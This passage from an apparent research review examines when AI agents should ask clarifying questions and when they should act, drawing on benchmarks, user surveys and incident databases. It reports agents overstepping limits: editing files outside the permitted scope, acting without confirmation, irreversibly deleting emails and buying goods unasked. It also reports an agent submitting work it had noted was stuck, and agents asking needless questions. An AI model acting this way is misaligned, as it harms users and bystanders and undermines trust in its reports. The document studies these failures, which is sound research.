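The option to ask later made the agents do worse, although they could still have asked everything at the beginning. They also understood less of what the client wanted. When Li and colleagues quizzed them on this, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 59% if it could ask while coding and 72% if it couldn't. The researchers suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements, much as Laban and colleagues found when instructions arrived in pieces. Or the agents may have asked less carefully because they expected another chance. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the agents chose when to ask. These were also two of the cheapest models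 in the study, and stronger ones might do better. Even so, asking during the work was much better than not asking.

Asking first has limits too. Across all nine models in the main test, agents typically stopped asking after getting full details of only 34 to 54% of the hidden requirements. With the real clients, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original requests came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

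### What the timing implies for each view

The case for waiting is strongest when the goal is missing and the agent is about to start. Waiting for every detail is harder to justify, since nearly a third of those real clients' later requirements emerged after the first quarter of the conversation. The experiments also don't test the view's main claim. In each one, the missing fact existed from the beginning and the simulated user only had to pass it on, but someone who hasn't decided on the tone of Taylor's toast can't supply it yet.

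On the value-of-information view, these results mean that an agent has to recalculate the value of asking as it works. Suppose that success is worth 10 and a question costs 2, and treat the scores above as chances of success. On MCP-Atlas, asking about a missing goal 10% of the way through the task adds 0.38 × 10 = 3.8, so the question is worth asking. At 30% it adds only 1, which is less than it costs. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same question adds 2.5 even at 90%. The agent therefore needs to estimate how much work an answer can still save, as well as how uncertain it is.

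Acting first looks reasonable for web tasks and code repairs, where late corrections often still fixed the result. It looks much worse for short tasks that commit the agent within a step or two, and for large software projects where new answers keep changing earlier assumptions. However, none of these agents had to state its assumptions. A user who saw "I'm using calendar quarters" at step two might have corrected it long before step 30.

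Experiments with fixed timing could also help people train models on outcomes, because they show how the same task turns out when an answer arrives at different points. It isn't clear that lessons from one model would apply to another. Gulati and colleagues report that models largely agreed on which tasks benefited from early answers, but their measure compares success scores, so the agreement could mean only that the same tasks were difficult for different models.

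Supporters of the permission view can find their best evidence in the results for missing constraints. An agent that never learns of a restriction may finish the job smoothly, so it can't wait until it gets stuck to ask. It's also hard to tell from average success rates when an agent needs permission. If the user wanted to check a cancellation notice before it went out, their answer is too late once the agent has sent it, even if sending it was the agent's first step.

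## Whether systems notice that information is missing

An agent can ask in time only if it notices that it lacks information. The strictest permission rule avoids this problem, because "ask before every deletion" applies whether or not the agent is in doubt. The other views depend on the agent noticing. An assistant that recognizes only one reading of "Cancel my Thursday meeting" will see no reason to ask and no assumption to state.

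Researchers have tried four main ways to detect missing information, and the Thursday request shows how each can fail. Suppose the calendar lists the budget review first and the supplier call second, but the user means the supplier call.

### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. But a single figure combines whether the request is clear with whether the model can carry it out. The assistant may report 95% because it is sure that it knows how to cancel a meeting. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore asks web agents to report two figures at each step, their confidence in their action and their "request uncertainty". A request uncertainty of 0 means that the goal allows exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means that it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference. The Thursday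 request should score at least 0.5. But if the assistant has just read an email about the budget review, it may report 0 because it never considered the supplier call.

A second method is to run the same request several times and measure how much the results differ. If seven of ten runs choose the budget review and three choose the supplier call, the *entropy*, a standard measure of disagreement, is:

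−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.88 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all ten runs agreed and 1 if they split evenly between two meetings. The method fails when every run makes the same wrong assumption. If the model tends to take the first meeting on the list, all ten runs will choose the budget review and the entropy will be 0. A hundred more runs would repeat the mistake. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that make this kind of assumption, falling back on confident "best guesses" from common engineering practice even when those guesses are wrong for the task.

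Sampling can also raise false alarms, since ten runs may agree on which meeting to cancel and differ only in how they word the cancellation notice. *CLAIM* (2026) combines entropy with the model's own judgement of whether a query is ambiguous. It found that the two catch different kinds of ambiguity and that neither is enough alone. The combination is less likely to help when every run makes the same assumption, because a model that always picks the first meeting will probably also judge the request to be clear.

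### Comparing what each reading would lead to

The third method, used by Dong and colleagues and by REVOIR, lists the things the user might mean and checks whether they call for different actions. An appendix to *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* shows how this differs from reducing uncertainty alone. If the designer removes the penalty for asking questions and replaces the value of the result with the logarithm of the probability assigned to the user's true intent, the value REVOIR assigns to a question equals the expected reduction in entropy. A system that maximises information gain therefore acts as if its only task were to learn the user's intent.

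This method can fail if the list leaves out the reading the user intended. Suppose the model lists "call off the budget review" and "call off the supplier call", asks which is right, and is told "the supplier call". It then cancels the call for everyone, when the user only wanted to withdraw. In both listed readings, "cancel" meant calling the meeting off, so the model asked which meeting the user meant but not whether they wanted to call it off or withdraw from it. A reading that isn't on the list has, in effect, a probability of zero, and updating the probabilities of the listed readings can't raise it.

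### Checking a tool's inputs

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, object that disagreement between answers can reflect the model's own weaknesses as well as a gap in the request. Their method looks for gaps in the tool's inputs instead. A tool's *schema* lists the inputs it takes, the values each can have and which of them it requires. Their agent, SAGE-Agent, uses the schema as follows:

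1. The language model proposes calls to the tool and marks any input it can't fill as unknown.
2. The program gives each input a certainty. A filled input counts as 1, an unknown input with n possible values counts as 1/n, and an unknown input with unlimited values counts as 0.0001. Multiplying these gives the certainty of the whole call.
3. If no call is certain enough, the model drafts questions. The program scores each one by how much it should raise the certainty of the best call, minus a penalty for returning to an input it has already asked about.
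4. The user's answer narrows the possible values, and the process repeats until a call is certain enough or no question adds much.

Suppose the calendar tool requires two inputs, which meeting to cancel and whether to cancel it for everyone or only for the user. If each has two possible values, the certainty of the tool call is ½ × ½ = ¼. The answer "the supplier call" settles the first input and raises the certainty to ½. The assistant still has to ask about the second, which is not in the list of readings above. If there were only one Thursday meeting, the first input would have one possible value and a certainty of 1, so the assistant would not ask which meeting to cancel, though a frame-based program might still do so.

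In tests with GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, 59.7% of SAGE-Agent's tool calls had all the right inputs, and it asked 1.39 questions per task. An agent with the same schema in its prompt scored 55.7% and asked 2.56 questions, so the main benefit was fewer questions. Even when the request already contained everything it needed, SAGE-Agent asked 1.08 needless questions per task, although Suri and colleagues describe this as approaching the ideal of zero.

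The method's weak point is that a language model fills in the form. If it writes "budget review" in the meeting field instead of marking the field as unknown, the formula treats the value as certain. The formula also treats all possible values as equally likely, so it gives the budget review a 50% chance, which is too high if the user has been complaining about the supplier all morning. It treats the inputs as independent too, but if someone else organised the supplier call, the user may not be able to cancel it for everyone, so the answer to one question would settle the other. And the method can't detect missing information that the form has no field for, such as the user's wish to phone the supplier before the notice goes out.

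### Finding the one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could identify the one missing piece of information in a problem. For example, a problem might say, "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" The model has to choose from a list the question about how many eggs Janet had at first. The benchmark covers school maths, logic puzzles and plans for stacking blocks. In some of the block problems, a block's position is unknown but doesn't affect the shortest plan, so the right choice is to ask nothing.

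The best models scored above 90% on maths, but the best scores were only 50% on logic (o1-preview) and 47% on block planning (an experimental Gemini 2.0 model). These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Two follow-up analyses are still useful because they separate skills that a single score combines.

The first analysis included only problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. On these, the Gemini model's accuracy in block planning rose only to 54%, so it often failed to find the right question for problems it could otherwise solve. The same analysis is less informative for the logic puzzles because their answers are true or false. A model counted as able to solve a puzzle if it got any complete version right, so a guess was often enough. Gemma 2 2B met this standard on 1,101 of the 1,150 puzzles, although it chose the right question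 for about one in a thousand.

In the second analysis, models received a mix of complete and incomplete problems and were told to answer "not sure" when something was missing. In block planning, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but three of the stronger models answered "not sure" on only 0.7 to 4.6%. Detecting that something was missing correlated only weakly with identifying what it was (0.09 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect). A model that learns to say "I need more information" may therefore still ask for the wrong thing.

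### Gaps that appear during the work

In QuestBench, the model can see everything relevant from the start. Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench, from April 2026, tests agents on gaps that they discover as they work. Its 300 tasks are split evenly between changing software and writing database queries. In each, trained annotators removed, obscured or contradicted three to five pieces of information that the agent needs and can't guess. One query, for instance, has to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11% when it saw only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before it starts exploring would miss most of the gaps.

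The agent can question a simulated colleague at any time. The colleague gives the missing information if the question targets one of the planted gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The main score, *Ask-F1*, penalises both needless questions and missed gaps:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

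If an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

With complete information, the four models tested passed 86 to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 5 to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 asked relevant questions about equally often (55% and 54% of the time), but GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%. On the software tasks, no model resolved more than 37% of the gaps, and all of them passed less than 10% of the tasks.

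The pass rates understate how well the models asked, because a model passes a task only if it resolves every gap. A model with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four only 14% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that information was missing but failed to act on it. In 45% of its failures in one category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to ask broad, poorly aimed questions on the database tasks.

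Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would avoid asking questions when a request is complete. Its measure of needless questions is also strict, because a sensible question counts as irrelevant if it concerns something the annotators didn't record.

### Facts that matter and facts that only look important

Ask2Decide, the November 2026 benchmark from *From Questions to Decisions*, tests whether agents ask about the right facts. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling nurses or routing vehicles, with 235 facts missing from the agent's records. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles without knowing that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. The first deadline changes the best plan. The second is its *twin*, a fact of the same form that leaves the best plan unchanged. An agent that works out what its plan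 depends on should ask about vehicle 1's deadline more often than vehicle 2's.

The benchmark's solver values each fact using a plan's *loss*, which is 1 if nobody can carry the plan out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. A fact's *regret* is the loss the agent still risks if it picks the safest plan without knowing whether the fact holds:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

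A fact has no regret if it doesn't change the best decision, even if it is bad news. In a candy-blending task, new prices for glucose syrup and maltose both reduce the profit, but only the maltose price changes the best recipe. The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's return time has a regret of 0.353 when the agent knows only its records, and 0.007 once it knows all the other missing facts. The agent therefore has to re-rank its remaining questions as it gets answers.

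The simulated operator answers only questions about specific objects, so a general question such as "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The researchers based its behaviour on 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, these people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

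The table shows how four models did. "Loss with all facts" is the loss from a single plan made with every fact available from the start. The facts found are those the operator disclosed before the first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all facts | Loss of first plan after asking | Relevant facts found | Twins found | Loss after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% | 0.42 |
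| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% | 0.62 |

On 58% of tasks, even GPT-6.1 Sol produced a first plan that nobody could carry out. It found relevant facts only 11 percentage points more often than twins, and part of that difference may be chance because each task was run only once. It asked more questions on 17 of the larger, harder problems (11.2 per task), but they were no better aimed than if it had ignored the plan, since it found 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

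Feedback helped every model, including GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost no questions. On the easy and medium tasks, the other three models ended with losses of 0.13 or less. This supports acting first when someone can check and reject a plan before anyone carries it out. It also means that a good final plan is weak evidence of how well the agent asked questions.

### Which ability is weakest

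A low score on these tests can come from failing to notice a gap, choosing the wrong question or not using the answer. Of these three steps, the strongest models seem to be worst at choosing the question. GPT-6.1 Sol asked eight questions per task, which suggests that it recognised its information was incomplete, although the instructions had also told it to ask before planning. Its loss of 0.03 when given all the facts shows that it could use them. It lacked a way to tell which facts its plan depended on.

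Having every fact at the start is easier than receiving answers during a conversation, so that comparison may overstate how well models use answers. A separate test on 24 of the smaller tasks comes closer to measuring this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was unworkable on at most two tasks when the operator's first message included all the facts, and on 14 to 16 when the model had to ask for them.

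Models differ widely in how often they notice that information is missing. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on transactions with NFTs, tokens that record ownership of digital items. Ten of the 15 models tested solved at most 30% of the artificial tasks that required clarification, while 12 solved more than 70% of those they could carry out without it. Across all 13 clarification tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on six, though the two models succeeded on the same number of tasks overall.

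### Do better models solve this by themselves?

Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard lets readers compare generations of models. Its scores are unlabeled but appear to be the percentage of tasks that a model passed in at least one of three attempts. The table shows the scores as of December 2026, with margins of error of about 3 to 6 points.

| OpenAI model | Score | Anthropic model | Score |
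|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |

Some of the older models' scores differ from those in the original paper, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 24% of tasks, so these figures are best compared with one another rather than with the paper's. The improvement is large by either set of scores. A model must resolve every gap to pass a task, so the best new models must be finding and resolving far more gaps than the April models.

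It is less clear that general ability produced the improvement. Scores fell between some successive versions, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47.8, ahead of the larger V4 Pro at 38.5. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers may have trained their models on these or similar ones. Models are also much better at general coding than at asking for missing information. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on a separate benchmark of fully specified software tasks and at 57.0 on HiL-Bench, though it ran the model with different software on each.

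The improvement may not carry over to other settings either. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 56.3 on HiL-Bench, a score it could only reach by asking many good questions, yet it asked 0.6 questions per task on Ask2Decide. This may be because agents run into the gaps in HiL-Bench as they work, while the records in Ask2Decide look complete. An agent that trusts the old return time for vehicle 1 can build a whole schedule without getting stuck.

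### Prompting and training

Instructions to ask don't reliably produce good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The HiL-Bench agents also had instructions to consult the colleague whenever they couldn't resolve something themselves. In the earlier timing experiment, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, despite a similar prompt.

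Training works better, at least on tests like the ones used for training. Suri and colleagues weighted a model's rewards by the certainty of its tool calls, so that asking earned a larger reward when certainty was low. On a test of when to call a tool, ask or decline, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 36.5% to 65.2%. Without this training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.7%, so extra size alone made almost no difference. The reported gains come from the best of three training runs, so typical gains would be somewhat smaller.

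Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on 120 HiL-Bench tasks from each domain, in separate runs. On new tasks in both domains, a larger share of the trained model's questions were relevant, and it resolved more of the gaps. Training on one domain also improved asking in the other, though by less. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, calls this transfer its most important finding. The transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of common database gaps, but each test used only 30 tasks.

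Their reward added 0.3 for a question that found a planted gap and subtracted 0.1 for one that found no gap or repeated an earlier question. On these figures alone, a question raises the expected reward if its chance of finding a gap is above 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. A further reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. A low threshold is reasonable when every task has three to five gaps, but a model trained only on such tasks never learns to recognize a complete request.

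Li, Wu and Meng's method addresses this with a separate reward that depends on whether each training query is ambiguous. Someone has to label the queries, and a labeller who assumes that "my Thursday meeting" means the first one on the calendar will mark the request as clear.

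## What early action and needless questions cost users

Training a model to ask questions requires setting a penalty for needless ones, and the penalties in the Thursday example were invented. The five views differ partly because they assume different penalties. People who favour waiting worry more about a hasty draft than about a good question, while those who favour acting first worry more about the question, at least when a mistake is easy to undo. Studies of real users can test some of these assumptions.

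### What users complain about

In October 2026, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, published a study of complaints on Reddit. They define a *delegation failure* as an agent handling a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations, even if the result is good. They left out complaints that a model simply wasn't capable enough. They collected and coded the reports as follows:

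1. They downloaded 163,487 posts from eight forums about AI agents and language models, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Several of the largest forums were about coding.
2. One researcher read posts until they had found 15 failures in each forum. The team sorted these 120 posts into categories.
3. GPT-5.1 searched larger samples for failures that fitted none of the categories, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23.
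4. GPT-5.1 then labelled failures in all the posts, and the researchers kept the labels in which it was at least 70% confident.

Two researchers checked the method by labelling 95 posts themselves. On average across the categories, 95% of the model's labels were right, but it found only 66% of the failures. In the full collection, the model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Three categories directly concern when to act or ask. The examples in the table come from scenarios the researchers based on the posts.

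| Failure | Example | Reports | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening the task without permission | The user limits an agent to one folder, but it edits files in another project | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking consequential action without confirmation | An agent uploads code changes that the user hasn't reviewed | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asking needlessly for input or permission | An agent that already has permission to edit keeps asking the user to confirm its plan | 81 | 1.2% |

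Reports of consequential action without confirmation outnumber reports of needless requests by more than three to one, or by more than nine to one with the wider tasks included. These counts do not show that agents act too early far more often than they ask too much, or that acting too early harms users several times as much.

### Why complaints don't give rates or prices

Reddit posts can't show how often agents ask needlessly, because they don't record how many questions the agents asked in total. Users also don't report every failure. They are probably more likely to post about an agent that overwrote a week of work than about having to click "continue" for the fifth time. If users reported one in ten unapproved actions but only one in a thousand needless questions, the counts would represent 2,760 actions and 81,000 questions. The bias can also run the other way, since users don't report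 actions they never noticed.

The counts don't measure cost either, because a lost afternoon and a lost database each count as one report.

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who use agents regularly, and the results confirm that complaints are a poor guide to what users experience. Each person read about five of the failures and said whether they had experienced them. How often Reddit users reported a failure had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced it (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Asking people for examples can also miss common failures. Of the participants who read about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 81% had experienced this, but nobody had mentioned it when asked at the start for an example of something going wrong.

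The survey is more useful for judging severity. Participants rated needless requests for input 1.93 on average, on a scale from 1 ("not at all serious") to 5 ("extremely serious"), significantly lower than the other failures. They considered consequential action without confirmation more serious and harder to notice than average. This fits the permission view and suggests an occasional needless question does users little harm.

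But only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and people who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious than people who had only imagined it. A failure rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as serious as one rated 2, so these ratings can't replace the invented values in the Thursday calculation. A failure can also get a low rating even when it causes a lot of work. One participant discarded everything an agent had changed and redid the fix by hand, but still called the failure only "slightly serious".

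### Failures that became public

A second taxonomy, from November 2026, uses public records instead of users' posts. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two databases of AI failures into 12 types, with some incidents belonging to more than one. In the largest type, *boundary violation* (261 incidents), a system did more than the user had asked or reached information they hadn't known it could reach. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 42, they couldn't undo the damage or get it put right. The collection includes Summer Yue's case, in which, by Wang and colleagues' account, the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails from her inbox.

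None of the 12 types covers needless questions. This is little evidence of how common or annoying such questions are, because the researchers included only incidents that had caused an actual failure or harm, and few people would report a chatbot to a public database for asking an unnecessary question. The 261 boundary violations also aren't comparable with the 276 Reddit reports of unconfirmed action, because in 170 of the violations the user was directly involved at each step. In one, a student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot and it lightened her skin, which is a serious failure but has little to do with acting too early.

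The incidents do show harm to people other than the user, which a survey of users can miss. One agent, while testing what it could do with a booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place, though that person had never used the agent. Likewise, if an assistant cancels the wrong Thursday meeting, everyone due to attend has to sort out the mistake, so an estimate of the harm that counts only the user's inconvenience would be too low.

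### When a question interrupts someone

How much a question bothers a user depends on what the user is doing when it arrives. In 2004 Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey interrupted people at different moments during computer tasks and found that the timing affected how annoyed and frustrated people became. In a 2008 experiment, Gloria Mark and colleagues found that people finished interrupted work faster, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. The time lost to an interruption can therefore be a misleading measure of how much it burdens people.

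Neither experiment involved an AI agent, but both results matter for delegated work. A question asked right after a request hardly interrupts the user, who is still looking at the screen, but the same question twenty minutes later may interrupt something else they are doing. An agent therefore has a reason to ask early, even if a late answer would still come in time to fix the result.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (continuous stretches of work), and experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something went wrong. As tasks became more complex, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users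 interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest.

The table lists the most common reasons, each as a share of the agent's stops or of the users' interruptions.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
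| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied context or corrections, though the percentages are approximate because Claude itself classified the reasons. In some of these cases the agent probably should have asked, and because it didn't, the user had to watch the work and step in. Other interruptions may have corrected ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

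The same research offers some support for acting first. Of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. But at that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions per task would average almost one irreversible action per task. Such actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers.

### Questions people welcome

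People often don't mind being asked. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a group dinner. Half of them answered two questions before each recommendation, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. This group rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They were also more satisfied with the assistant than people who got a recommendation straight away (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and felt that it better understood what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9). They asked to change the recommendation because of personal taste 11% of the time, compared with 19% for the others.

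These questions were unusually good, better than those many assistants ask. GPT-5 wrote three candidates for each, and two researchers picked the one most likely to affect the recommendation. Each question offered two options and gave an advantage and a drawback of both. Zheng and colleagues cite research on web search in which good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore and helped them find things, while poor ones hindered them.

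In other studies, users complain mostly about having to repeat themselves. In the Reddit-based scenario, the agent already had the files, clear instructions and permission to edit, but kept asking for confirmation. The CollabLLM participant who complained had to answer the same questions repeatedly. People seem to welcome a question that offers them a real choice and visibly changes the result, and to resent one they have already answered. It isn't clear which of these features matters most, because Zheng and colleagues didn't vary them separately.

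### How a good question can lower someone's guard

Zheng and colleagues also found a cost that participants didn't seem to notice. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, the user needed a lock installed within a week, and the assistant recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirement was always in the on-screen instructions, so participants could spot the error by comparing the recommendation with them.

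People who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading its recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. They accepted more of the correct recommendations without changes (76% against 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% against 39%). They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

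Grounding may explain this. A user who has told the assistant that they will install the lock themselves, and sees that detail in the recommendation, may feel that the installation is settled and not check the deadline. The user takes the assistant's understanding of one detail as evidence that it got the rest right.

A question can still be worth asking if it makes the recommendation more accurate, and the acceptance rates show roughly how much more accurate it has to be:

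faulty recommendations accepted without questions = 0.39 × error rate without questions

faulty recommendations accepted with questions = 0.52 × error rate with questions

The second figure is lower only if the error rate with questions is less than 75% (0.39 ÷ 0.52) of the rate without them. Users therefore accept fewer faulty recommendations only if the questions prevent more than a quarter of the errors. Asking which Thursday meeting the user means could easily do that, but a question about whether they want to install a lock themselves doesn't help the assistant respect the deadline.

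The 25% figure is only a rough guide. People who answered questions also got recommendations that matched their preferences, while the others got one of the two options at random, so the better fit may account for some of the difference. Nobody had to use the lock they chose, and real buyers might check more carefully. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how often they explicitly pointed out the fault (30% with questions and 38% without).

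### Whether simulated users reveal these costs

A simulated user has no other work to return to and never gets tired of typing, so tests with simulated users may miss much of the burden a question puts on a real person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Deng and colleagues used for their clarifier, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role.

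The human customers wrote shorter messages and volunteered less information than the simulated ones. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of their messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and a participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o volunteered more and finished the same task in three. The simulated customers were also politer and less accusatory. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated them, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

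A benchmark built on such users would therefore tend to understate both how many questions an assistant needs to ask and how much effort people spend answering them. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had asked too many questions and how much effort the answers had taken. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey and generally rated the experience more favorably than people did, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

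Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less realistic. In a trial on 50 tasks, researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite but no more emotional, and its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Different groups of people, compared with each other, scored 92.7 on the same index.

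The choice of simulator can also affect the result as much as the method under test. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent's success rate changed by nearly nine percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Deng and colleagues' clarifier raised success by less than four points. They used the same simulator throughout, so the comparison was fair, but it doesn't show that the gain would hold with real customers.

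Language models can understate or overstate user satisfaction. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers completed about as many tasks as people and took a similar number of turns, but they chose different products and reported less satisfaction and trust. Separate language models that judged the conversations overestimated how satisfied people were. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) found a closer match between simulated users and people. People asked the agent more clarifying questions than simulated colleagues did, but the conversations and results were otherwise similar. People in that study answered from documents supplied by the researchers, which left less room for indecision.

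Simulated users may therefore be good enough to test whether a question gets the missing fact, but they are unreliable for measuring how much people mind being asked. Even the human participants may understate this, since Zhou and colleagues paid them to play a customer, and someone with a real flight to change is likely to be less patient.

### What counts as help

Researchers don't agree on what an assistant should achieve, so better data on how early action and needless questions harm users wouldn't settle when it should ask. For example, the data wouldn't settle whether an assistant should ask anything before it answers the request "Write a toast for Taylor's retirement party on Friday, two minutes at most."

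One assistant drafts a light-hearted toast at once. The user spends eight minutes reading it and requesting changes, and ends up with a decent toast that fits the limit. Another assistant first asks what people should remember about Taylor. The user thinks for three minutes and describes how Taylor kept everyone calm the year the office flooded. The assistant writes a moving speech about that story. The user spends a minute reading it and gladly accepts it, without noticing that it takes three minutes to say aloud. On Friday morning they time it, then spend ten minutes cutting it.

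| Measure | Drafting assistant | Asking assistant | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the conversation, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | Asking |
| Toast fits the two-minute limit | Yes | No | Drafting |
| User's time by the end of the conversation | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | Asking |
| User's time by Friday | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | Drafting |
| User has worked out what they want to say | No | Yes | Asking |

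The numbers are invented, but studies have found similar disagreements. Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied after answering questions, and they also accepted more mistakes. In STORM, the assistants that satisfied simulated users most did the least to make the users' intent clearer. If satisfaction is the goal, an assistant should wait only as long as the user enjoys the conversation, whether or not waiting improves the toast.

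Task success depends on who judges it, even though it seems more objective. τ-bench checks whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A customer may not know that the agent changed the wrong record, and the check may reject a good solution. Whoever judges it, task success gives an assistant a reason to wait only for details that affect the result, such as the time limit if the user hadn't mentioned one.

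A question reduces the user's total effort when it saves more time on corrections than it takes to answer. The result can depend on which part of the interaction the researcher times. Zheng and colleagues' participants spent about 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each recommendation when they had answered questions first, but this doesn't include the time they took to answer. If answering two questions took less than 46 seconds, the questions saved time overall, although some of the saving came from participants checking less carefully.

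Supporters of waiting most value a better understanding of what users want. This benefit justifies a longer wait than any other, but on its own it gives the assistant no reason to stop asking questions.

An assistant that oversteps could also score well on all of these measures. It might, for instance, email a draft of the toast to Taylor's colleagues without asking and use their suggestions to improve it. Mittal and colleagues cite a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which people often regretted delegating to an agent that had gone beyond what they intended, even when they rated its work a success.
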